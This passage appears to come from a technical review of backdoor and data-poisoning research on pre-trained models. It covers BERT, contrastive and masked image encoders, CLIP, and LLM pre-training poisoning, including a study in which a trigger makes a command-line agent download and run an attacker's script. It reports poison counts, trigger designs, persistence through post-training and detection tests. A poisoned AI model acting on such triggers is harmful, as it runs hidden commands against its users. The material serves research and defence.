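| News topics (AG News) | 5.62% | 34.75% | 78.02% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the NeuBA backdoor on long film reviews, leaving a lift of less than two points. The stronger attack kept a lift of at least 58 points on all five tasks. A user who knew only that someone had tampered with the model couldn't predict which outcome would occur.

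Fine-tuning on more clean data weakens a backdoor more than making extra passes through the same data. Shen, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 product reviews. Most triggers kept their strength on the smaller sets, began to weaken at about 128,000 reviews and no longer worked at 512,000. Over 25 training passes, most triggers weakened a little at first and then no further. Repeating the same examples adds no new information, and once the model fits them, its weights hardly change. Most of the classification datasets that the researchers found on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples.

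The task's vocabulary also affects how long a trigger lasts. Triggers such as "great" and "bad" faded quickly when the user trained the model to judge reviews, because that training changes how the model handles those words.

The online shop downloads a finished assistant, so it has no new classifier to train. The closest evidence is the Llama experiment by Souly and colleagues, which needed up to 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones to bring the ASR close to zero. Training on the shop's 20,000 conversations might weaken a backdoor in the assistant without removing it.

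Some users replace part of a downloaded model with random weights before fine-tuning, hoping to erase any backdoor. This also removes useful knowledge. When Wang and colleagues tested it against TransTroj in ResNet-18 on the pet-breed task, the ASR stayed high until they reset the last four layers. It then fell from 99.73% to 32.92%, but accuracy also fell, from 88.33% to 79.49%. Zhao and colleagues found that resetting layers in BERT barely affected the attack by Shen, Ji and colleagues, which still had an ASR of 98.95% on short film reviews.

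Many users of large language models train only small add-on modules, as in LoRA. The downloaded weight matrix W stays fixed and the user trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a LoRA rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, the user trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.8%. The experiments above didn't test how often backdoors survive this kind of training.

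The arithmetic shows that the tampered weights are all still there, so anyone who switches the module off gets the original backdoored model back. With the module on, BA could still weaken the backdoor by changing how the model responds to the trigger. But clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly favor such a change. Until someone measures this effect, users should assume the backdoor survives.

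### Strange results on tasks the attacker ignored

Attackers often design a backdoor for one task, but people use a published model for many others. *Backdoor Complications* (2026) examines how backdoors affect these other tasks, using three language models and 15 datasets. After fine-tuning for an unrelated task, a backdoored model often assigned texts containing the trigger to one arbitrary class. This effect, which the attacker did not intend, could reveal the backdoor.

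*The Ripple Effect* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, includes figures for T5, another pre-trained language model. In one case, a class in an unrelated 14-class task received 8.29% of the texts without the trigger and 100% with it. The study measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the trigger makes no difference to how often the model chooses each class:

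D = Σ q_k × ln(q_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of texts in class k without the trigger, and q_k is the share with it. When every triggered text goes into a class that normally receives 8.29% of texts, D is ln(1/0.0829), or about 2.49. Other backdoors in the same model each sent at least 99.7% of triggered texts to a single class, and the class varied with the backdoor.

The collapse follows from how these attacks work. If a trigger gives every text nearly the same features, any classifier will give those texts the same label, whether or not the attacker has any use for that label. A flower classifier built on an encoder with a truck backdoor would probably assign most triggered pictures to one kind of flower.

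A defender can look for this without knowing the attacker's target. A user could insert candidate words into ordinary texts and check whether any word sends nearly all of them to one class. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so trying each on 20 texts would take about 600,000 short runs, which is practical for a model of that size. The test would miss triggers made of several words. It would also flag some words in clean models, such as "tomatoes" in the film-review model that Tao and colleagues examined. To check for such false alarms, a user can try the same word on a model fine-tuned from a different download.

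An attacker can prepare for this test. *Backdoor Complications* also describes an attack that suppresses the side effects by training on extra datasets from other tasks. The suppression carried over to tasks that weren't among those datasets, and the attack success rate on the intended task stayed nearly perfect. A collapse into one class is still good reason to investigate a download, but a model that passes the test may have a backdoor.

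## Poisoned pre-training data in image models

Pre-training images have no labels, so an attacker who poisons them has none to falsify. The attacker also cannot adjust the encoder, because the developer runs the training.

Adding the trigger to random pictures has little effect. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) tested this by adding a trigger patch to about 6,500 pictures, or 5% of the training set. Accuracy on triggered pictures was 41.70%, compared with 46.63% for a clean encoder. The patch appeared on pictures of all kinds, so the data didn't link it to a particular class.

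The attacker stamps the trigger only on pictures that already show the target class, because their content, rather than a label, has to link the trigger to that class.

### Stamping half of the Rottweilers

Saha and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 pictures in 100 classes. They picked a class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a coloured patch at a random spot on half of its pictures, about 650 in all, or 0.5% of the dataset. They pre-trained encoders on the poisoned dataset without labels, then trained a classifier on a small set of clean, labelled pictures.

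Much like SimCLR, three of the encoders (MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF) learn by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Two random crops of a dog can look very different, since one may show an ear and the other a leg. The patch looks almost the same in both, so the encoder can easily match them by detecting it. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, its features end up close to theirs, and the classifier may then label a goose with the patch as a Rottweiler.

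The table gives averages over ten target classes, each with its own patch. The paper reports the number of misclassified pictures, and the table shows this as a share of the 4,950 test pictures outside the target class.

| Pre-training method | Baseline ASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 0.3% | 29.1% |
| MSF | 0.3% | 16.8% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 9.3% |
| MAE | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| RotNet | 1.0% | 1.3% |
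| Jigsaw | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The attack barely affected RotNet and Jigsaw, older methods that train a model to predict how far a picture has been rotated or how its shuffled pieces fit together. This fits the proposed mechanism, because neither method matches two copies of a picture.

Results for individual target classes varied widely around the averages. With BYOL, the attack success rate (ASR) was 74.4% when the target was gas masks and 5.8% when it was vacuum cleaners. The patch changed along with the class, so either could explain the difference.

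The amount of poison also mattered. With MoCo v2, stamping the trigger on every picture of the target class (1% of the dataset) raised the average attack success rate to 34.0%. At 0.05%, or about 65 pictures, the poisoned encoder was hardly different from a clean one.

The attack looked much weaker on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Saha and colleagues put the patch on all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler training pictures, but the model classified only about 2% of triggered test pictures as Rottweilers. However, the five classes that gained the most pictures when the trigger was added were all dog breeds, including Dobermans and Staffordshire bull terriers. The model had learned to associate the patch with something like "dog", which might be enough for some attackers.

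The target class doesn't have to come from the original dataset. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) added 700 pictures of one dish, stamped with a trigger, to ImageNet-100 and pre-trained a BYOL encoder on the combined data. On a task with 101 kinds of food, the resulting classifier assigned about 63% of the other triggered pictures to that dish, compared with 0.6% when the encoder was clean.

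### Stronger attacks and conflicting measurements

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, considered the stamping method weak because the patch always appears with the target class. Both crops of a stamped Rottweiler come from a picture of a Rottweiler, so the encoder can match them by the dog alone. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, puts the patch and an object from the target class in separate parts of an unrelated background, so that one crop may catch the object and the other the patch. Matching those crops links the patch directly to the object. The attacker needs only three pictures of the target class, while stamping takes hundreds.

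Saha and colleagues found that the ASR fell from 9.3% to 1.1% when they put the patch in only one of the two copies, which seemed to rule out this kind of link. The two findings may still be compatible. Both copies in that test came from a picture of the target class, so the encoder could ignore the patch. In a CorruptEncoder picture, the crop with the patch may contain no part of the target object.

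Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, describe the weakness mathematically. Take a picture of a panda with the trigger. The similarity between its features and those of the target class is:

s = α / √(α² + r²)

Here α is the part of the panda picture's features that points towards the target class, and r is the size of everything else, including any panda features the encoder detects. Stamping the patch on pictures of the target class trains the encoder to increase α but not to reduce r. With α = 1, the similarity is only 0.45 when r = 2, but 0.89 when r = 0.5. Chen and colleagues' attack also includes triggered pictures of other things, which trains the encoder to ignore what is around the patch.

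Research groups get very different results for the same attack, so it is hard to tell how much better the newer attacks are. All the figures below are for MoCo v2 encoders pre-trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with 0.5% of the images poisoned.

| Measured by | Stamping | CorruptEncoder | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 9.3% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.5% | 96.2% | – |
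| Tejankar and colleagues | 14.2% | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 50.9% | 55.1% | 84.8% |

The choice of class and patch could explain some of this, since the ASR in the original MoCo v2 runs ranged from 1.9% to 29.9%, but it can't easily explain 50.9%. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) gives more reason to doubt these attacks. In its CIFAR10 tests with 1% poison, stamping reached between 13% and 39%, and CorruptEncoder stayed at around 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. On ImageNet-100, stamping almost completely failed.

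Some high ASRs are also less impressive when compared with the baseline. Chen and colleagues tested BLTO, an attack in which a trained network generates the trigger, and got an ASR of about 99% on CIFAR10. But clean encoders already led to 80% to 90% of the triggered images being classified as the target class, so the attack raised the rate by between 9 and 18 percentage points.

Even so, contrastive encoders are clearly vulnerable to this kind of poisoning. Several groups have produced large effects by poisoning 0.5% of the data, and *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes extensions to object detection and to less visible triggers. It is still unclear how reliably an attacker could do this without knowing the developer's settings.

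### Captions as a substitute for labels

Models such as CLIP learn from pictures with captions, and a caption can act much like a label. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a small patch on arbitrary pictures and gave them captions describing the target class. If the target is basketball, a patched picture of a cat might have the caption "a photo of a kid playing with a basketball". Training pulls the features of each picture towards those of its caption, so the model learns to associate the patch with basketball whatever else the picture shows.

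The model can also reduce its error by changing how it represents the caption, which would leave the image encoder unharmed. The attack therefore uses many different captions, which makes it easier for the model to change the patch's features once than to change the features of every caption.

With 300 poisoned examples in a dataset of 3 million (0.01%), the ASR reached about 50% when the model classified pictures by comparing them with text descriptions. The main stamping experiments used a poisoning rate 50 times higher. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M for less than $60 a year by buying expired domains.

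The result may not hold for a user who trains a separate classifier on CLIP's features. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work with text descriptions but fail with a trained classifier on the same encoder, and they didn't find out why.

They also studied what determines success, using a measure that takes less compute than the ASR. They compared the features of pairs of pictures and found an average similarity of about 0.1 for ordinary pairs and 0.78 for pairs with the trigger, a gap of around five standard deviations. With 300 poisoned examples, this gap stayed about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75, it held steady up to about a million examples and then shrank. As in the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, at least when there are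 enough of them.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a later study of poisoned captions, supports this. It enlarged the dataset while keeping the poisoning rate fixed, so the number of poisoned samples grew too. Attack success rose quickly and then levelled off.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A network with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million acquired it in some runs, and one with 30 million acquired it in every run. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue, but these results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

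Chen and colleagues compared attacks on captioned images, using 250 poisoned examples in a set of 50,000 (0.5%, incorrectly given as 0.05% in their paper). Stamping the trigger on pictures of the target class gave an ASR of 87.1%, while stamping it on unrelated pictures with captions for the target class gave 100%. The second attack is also easier because the attacker doesn't have to collect pictures of the target class.

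In an attack by Carlini and Terzis, three poisoned examples out of 3 million made the model misclassify one particular picture 40% of the time. The claim that poisoning one millionth of the data is enough comes from this attack, which isn't a backdoor because it involves no trigger.

### One trigger on MAE

MAE learns by reconstructing hidden patches rather than from captions or pairs of matching crops, so the explanation for why stamping works on contrastive encoders doesn't apply to it. In the first table above, the ASR against MAE rose only from 0.3% to 1.7%.

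That comparison wasn't quite fair, because Saha and colleagues retrained the whole MAE network on clean labelled pictures but trained only a classifier on top of the contrastive encoders, and retraining alone can weaken a backdoor. Tejankar and colleagues provide a better comparison, using the same type of network (ViT-B) and full retraining for both methods. The ASR was about 14% for MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and 2% for MAE. The MAE figure is an average over four target classes and the MoCo v3 figure over ten, but the gap is large enough to suggest that retraining isn't the whole explanation.

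Shen and colleagues removed the problem by keeping the encoder fixed. They pre-trained MAE and CAE from scratch on ImageNet20, with airliners as the poisoned class, and then trained only a classifier for each task. Single-trigger poisoning again had little effect on MAE. The ASR on CIFAR10 was 53.04%, only 2.83 points above the baseline of 50.21%. On STL10, the ASR rose 13.78 points above the baseline.

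They suspected that masking was hiding the trigger during training, and responded by putting nine copies of it on each poisoned picture.

### Nine triggers on MAE and CAE

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for both kinds of poisoning, with the baseline in brackets. Shen and colleagues used ImageNet20 as a task only with MAE.

| Model | Task | ASR, one trigger | Lift (points) | ASR, nine triggers | Lift (points) |
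|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | CIFAR10 | 53.04% (50.21%) | 2.83 | 98.89% (57.04%) | 41.85 |
| MAE | STL10 | 28.88% (15.10%) | 13.78 | 97.74% (17.51%) | 80.23 |
| MAE | ImageNet20 | 21.40% (9.90%) | 11.50 | 61.00% (8.10%) | 52.90 |
| MAE | CIFAR100 | 19.75% (4.34%) | 15.41 | 19.44% (1.84%) | 17.60 |
| CAE | CIFAR10 | 26.58% (28.29%) | −1.71 | 51.95% (34.54%) | 17.41 |
| CAE | STL10 | 12.46% (11.68%) | 0.78 | 15.66% (12.53%) | 3.13 |
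| CAE | CIFAR100 | 8.61% (6.05%) | 2.56 | 14.14% (8.97%) | 5.17 |

On three of the four MAE tasks, the extra triggers turned a weak attack into a strong one. Extra triggers have much less effect on a contrastive encoder. When Tejankar and colleagues used five triggers instead of one on MoCo v3, the attack success rate rose only from 34.5% to about 40%.

CIFAR100 is the exception for MAE, since nine triggers did no better than one there. The slightly higher lift comes entirely from a lower baseline. CIFAR100 has no airplane class, so triggered pictures could at best be assigned to a related class, as with the truck backdoor in the release phase.

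The results for CAE are much weaker, and only the lift on CIFAR10 is sizeable. The 3.13-point lift on STL10 could easily be noise, because two CAE encoders can differ by about that much for no obvious reason. On CIFAR10, for instance, the poisoned encoder was 2.69 points more accurate than the clean one on ordinary pictures, and poisoning is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

According to the abstract, the method compromises models built with masked image modeling, but the only figure it gives for the pre-training phase is MAE's 98.89% on CIFAR10. It would be fairer to say that nine-trigger poisoning can give one such model, MAE, a strong backdoor for some tasks. The experiments covered only two models and the results differed greatly between them, so they don't support a claim about masked image models in general.

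These results also don't show that CAE is safe. CAE was trained for only 100 passes through the pre-training data, compared with 200 for MAE, so the poison had less time to take effect. Either this or CAE's different training objective could have weakened the attack. Masking alone is an unlikely reason, because CAE hides only half of each picture, compared with three quarters for MAE, so CAE's encoder should have received more of the trigger.

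### Thirty percent of the airliners

The main experiments poisoned 4.5% of the pre-training pictures. Each of the 20 classes makes up only 5% of the data, so the attacker had stamped the trigger on 90% of the airliner pictures, or roughly 1,170 out of about 1,300.

At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, or 30% of the class, the attack success rate on STL10 was still 95.76%. That is about 390 poisoned images, fewer than Saha and colleagues used in their main experiments.

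Poisoning 30% of a class would be harder for a real attacker than adding 390 pictures, because attackers can usually only add pictures to the web and can't stamp the ones a developer collects from elsewhere. If the developer already has 1,300 clean pictures of airliners, the attacker would need to add about 560 stamped ones to make up 30% of the total. If the developer has a million, the attacker would need to add about 430,000.

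Which of these numbers matters depends on whether the attack needs a certain number of poisoned images or a certain share of the class. Shen and colleagues changed both at once, so their test can't separate their effects. Carlini and Terzis's results suggest that the count matters, but their captions linked the patch to the target in every poisoned example. Without captions, clean images of airliners could weaken the link by showing that airliners usually have no patch.

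### The limits of a 20-class test

Shen and colleagues used 20 classes to save computing time, since each model has about 100 million parameters or more. The dataset had roughly 26,000 pictures, about 2% of ImageNet. Poisoning 1.5% of it put the trigger in 390 pictures, or about one in 67. In the full ImageNet, the same 390 pictures would be one in 3,300, and the encoder would also have to learn 980 other classes. In the contrastive experiments, moving from 100 classes to 1,000 cut the ASR for the exact target to about 2%, even when every picture of the target carried the trigger.

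The small dataset also produced weak encoders, which probably contributed to the high baselines on CIFAR10. If a model already misclassifies some patched pictures as airplanes, it may be easier to make it do so more often.

More training might not help the defender. A better encoder detects real objects more reliably, but it may also be better at detecting the patch, and the larger image-text models were easier to backdoor. Settling this would require pre-training MAE on the full ImageNet or a web-scale collection with a few hundred stamped pictures, training a clean copy for comparison, and repeating the test with several target classes.

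## Poisoned pre-training data in language models

An attacker who gets a document into a language model's pre-training data can write both the trigger and the text that should follow it, which isn't possible with MAE's unlabelled photographs. With text, the attacker's problems are the size of the corpus, which can run to trillions of tokens, and post-training on clean data.

### From a share of the corpus to a number of documents

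Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in pre-training data still affects the finished chatbot. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens in their main runs. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) with clean data. They tested each of four attacks in separate models.

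| What the poison taught | Needs a trigger | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | No | Survived |

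The last attack isn't a backdoor, since it affects everyone who asks about the topic. The harmful-request backdoor had some effect, because the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text. The researchers suspect their models were too weak to learn anything as complex as a coherent harmful answer.

The gibberish attack also worked with less poisoned data. A poisoning rate of 0.01% was about as effective as 0.1%, and the lowest rate with a clear effect after post-training was 0.001%, or a million tokens.

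Every model in that study saw the same amount of text, so the results couldn't show whether a larger corpus needs more poison. If the required share were fixed, attacking a large model would take a great deal of poisoned text. Zhang and colleagues argued that poisoning 0.1% was feasible because an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their corpus. But Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3 collection, where the same edits would affect about 0.004% of documents.

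Souly and colleagues designed their pre-training experiments to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of data. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was again designed to produce gibberish.

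The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. It also emerged after a similar number of poisoned documents in all the models, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

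The researchers didn't test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum could be well below 250. The poisoning rates in the earlier result and this one, 0.001% and 0.00016%, differ by a factor of six, but the token counts, one million and 420,000, differ by a factor of only about 2.4.

### Batches, timing and later clean text

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other mixtures by resuming the training of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its published intermediate checkpoints. This time the backdoor switched the model from English to German.

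A model processes a batch of examples before each update to its weights. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often these batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The frequency made little difference, and the attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. But when poisoned examples made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor.

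Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples, so 1,000 poisoned ones would be spread over about ten updates if they made up 10% of each batch, but only two if they made up 50%. In a real corpus, a few hundred poisoned documents scattered among billions would rarely fall in the same batch, so such clustering would hardly affect an attacker.

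The amount of clean text the model saw before the poisoned text also made little difference. The researchers started from checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. At the same learning rate, four fully poisoned batches were enough to produce a high attack success rate from each checkpoint.

Later training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The ASR fell slowly from close to 100% over at least 1,700 further steps. How fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but three mixtures were too few to reveal a pattern. With one mixture, the ASR at first fell faster than with another, but it was higher after 3,000 steps. In a separate run with five poisoned batches near the end of training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean training as the last. Ordinary pre-training could therefore take a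 very long time to remove a backdoor.

### Why extra clean data gives so little protection

Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it gives the model little reason to unlearn what should follow. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical account of a related effect, using a classifier small enough to solve exactly:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

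The sign of f(x) decides between two classes. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term is a simple learned feature that responds to inputs far along one direction, u. The numbers β and c are also learned. An attacker takes a share π of one class's examples, shifts them by a trigger of strength α and relabels them as the other class.

Without the squared term, the classifier detects the trigger only through the shift in the average of the poisoned examples, and the attack's success depends on π × α². If u lines up with the trigger, the squared term becomes a trigger detector, and success depends on π × α⁴. The trigger strength needed for a given ASR therefore grows at different rates as the poisoned share shrinks:

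- without the learned feature, α is proportional to π^(−1/2)
- with it, α is proportional to π^(−1/4)

If the poisoned share is cut by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. In tests on artificial data and three small image datasets, networks that learned their own features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate than networks with frozen features.

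This explains why a tiny share of poison can have more effect than simple models predict, but it doesn't fully explain the 250-document result. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows, the formula still requires the trigger's strength to grow in proportion to the fourth root of the dataset's size. A string of text also has no obvious equivalent of α.

For general damage to a model, the share of bad data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training tokens and compared each model with a clean one trained in the same way. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

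Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a wasn't a whole number, changed during training and was higher in larger models. Halder and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and their poisoning rates were higher than those in backdoor studies. If the law holds at a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, the damage would be negligible, and a developer who watches only perplexity on clean text would get no warning of a working backdoor.

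The figure of 250 is not universal. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that planted a backdoor in a four-billion-parameter agent to make it issue hidden tool calls. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, even though poison made up almost half of the data in some runs, and success became common only from about 1,000. The German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted by fine-tuning needed 50 to 90. The models were different, so the comparison is loose, but the required count clearly depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

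### A backdoor that emerges during clean post-training

Gibberish or German output is easy to measure in a base model, but few people use base models. Hu and colleagues traced a more dangerous backdoor through to a finished command-line agent, which turns a user's request into a command for the computer to run. When the trigger appears, the agent's answer includes a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

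Researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Each model then went through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on shell tasks. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, an ordinary string that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.

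The table gives the average Pass@32 (at least one success in 32 attempts) over three seeds.

| Trigger | Model | After pre-training | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
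| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The 30.2% average is misleading because one of the three base models scored 85.0%, while the others scored 1.3% and about 4%. In the rest of the table, the backdoor is weak after pre-training, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data makes it stronger.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the conversation format. The process probably works like this:

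1. During pre-training, the poisoned documents link the trigger to the attacker's command.
2. The tester sends the base model a request in the finished agent's chat format. The model hasn't learned this format or the habit of answering with a command, and it scores about zero even on ordinary shell tasks. It usually continues the text in some other way.
3. SFT teaches the model to read a request in that format and reply with a command.
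4. When a request contains the trigger, the link from pre-training makes the attacker's command a likely reply.

SFT contains no poison, but it teaches the model the skill that the backdoor needs. This step isn't always necessary, since the unusual base model reached 85.0% without it. The researchers don't explain what made that run different.

The later stages changed little. DPO left the success rate almost the same, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly in some cases.

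Tests of general ability also didn't reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, 67.2% of the poisoned models' shell commands began correctly, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

### Stating a rule or showing examples

All the results in the table come from poisoned documents that state the rule connecting the trigger to the command in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that show example conversations in which an assistant follows the rule, but these were much less effective. In the finished 4B agent, Pass@32 with the ordinary string was 92.7% for stated rules and 3.2% for examples. With the rare string, it was 10.5% and 0.0%.

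Their explanation is that examples teach a pattern of response that later clean conversations overwrite, while a stated rule becomes something like a fact that the model can use in new situations. The experiments clearly show the difference but don't test this explanation directly. But examples can also leave lasting backdoors. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations, and their gibberish backdoor survived.

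This result makes poisoned data harder for developers to filter out. Developers can search web text for conversations, but a document that states a rule looks like any other technical document.

### Which behaviours clean post-training removes

The harmful-request backdoor probably fared differently from the surviving backdoors because of what the clean data teaches. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used the same public collection of human safety preferences for SFT and DPO. Training on this collection directly discourages harmful answers, and Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training on data from it deactivated a similar backdoor in fine-tuned models. But the collection has little bearing on which shell command an agent should choose, so training on it does not specifically discourage the attacker's command.

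Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models directly against the German backdoor, as they had done with GPT-3.5-Turbo, this time using 2,000 German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the models had first been trained to follow instructions. The researchers don't consider this a realistic test of post-training.

A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary post-training will remove a backdoor. Safety training may well remove one that unlocks harmful answers, but it protects much less against a backdoor whose behaviour its data doesn't cover.

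### Larger models

With stated rules, the average success rate after every stage of post-training was higher in larger models. For the ordinary string, the final Pass@32 ranged across the three seeds from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6B, from 24.4% to 83.5% at 1.7B and from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4B. The ranges for the two smaller sizes overlap, but the 4B range is above both. All three sizes were trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the quantity of data can't explain the trend. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rarely seen link through post-training.

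Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison, whose effect faded more in the largest model than in the smallest. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the base models of every size preferred the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models did. After SFT, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of this effect (about 40%), and the largest kept 2.6 points (about 14%).

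A preference has no trigger, so ordinary training can affect it more easily than a link that only a particular string activates. The models were also smaller, and Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences did survive in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In their backdoor experiments, only the prompt-repeating attack clearly grew stronger with model size. There is good evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to some backdoors within the range of sizes tested, but not that they are more vulnerable to poisoning in general.

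### What happened at lower doses

Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents in their main runs and far fewer in other tests. The table gives the final Pass@32, and each result comes from a single seed. The first three runs used the full 100 billion tokens. In the others, corpus size increased with model size.

| Model and corpus | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Final Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
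| 4B, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 4B, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 | 20.8% |
| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | Ordinary string | 2,500 | 0.0% |
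| 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | Ordinary string | 2,500 | 0.0% |

Five more runs with 250 documents, covering both triggers and up to 4 billion parameters, all ended at 0.0%.

At 2,500 documents, 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%) activated the backdoor at least once. Only about 22 of 32,000 individual answers (0.07%) contained the command. The same tasks without the trigger never produced the command, so the effect is probably real, but it is close to the limit of what the test could detect.

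The 20.8% for the 1.7B model is hard to reconcile with the other results. In the main experiment, models of the same size were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus, but averaged only 4.0%. The difference could be due to chance variation in a single seed, or the extra clean text could have weakened the backdoor, in which case the number of poisoned documents alone doesn't determine success. Repeating these runs with more seeds would help distinguish the two explanations.

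The 4B model with the ordinary string was by far the most vulnerable combination, but nobody tested it with any number of documents between 250 and about 500,000.

### Why 250 documents worked in one study and failed in the other

Souly and colleagues produced a strong backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues produced none with the same number. The results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in several ways.

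The agent backdoor is harder to learn than the gibberish one, because almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, while the agent has to produce a working command containing the attacker's address in response to requests it has never seen. *SilentCall* also found that an agent backdoor needed many more examples than the simpler behaviours in other fine-tuning experiments.

Souly and colleagues also measured the gibberish backdoor at an earlier stage, at the end of pre-training, before any post-training could weaken it. They didn't test whether the 250-document version survives a realistic post-training process. It might, since the gibberish backdoor in the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues survived post-training at a dose of about a million tokens.

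The two studies' document counts aren't directly comparable because the documents differ in length, averaging 1,680 tokens in the gibberish study and about 200 in the agent study. The 250 gibberish documents therefore held about 420,000 tokens, much closer to the 500,000 in 2,500 agent documents than to the 50,000 in 250 agent documents. With similar numbers of poisoned tokens, the gibberish attack was reliable, but the agent attack activated on 1.4% of prompts.

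Most of the low-dose agent results are zeros from single runs. Results in the main experiments varied so much between seeds that a zero in one run can't rule out a modest success rate in another.

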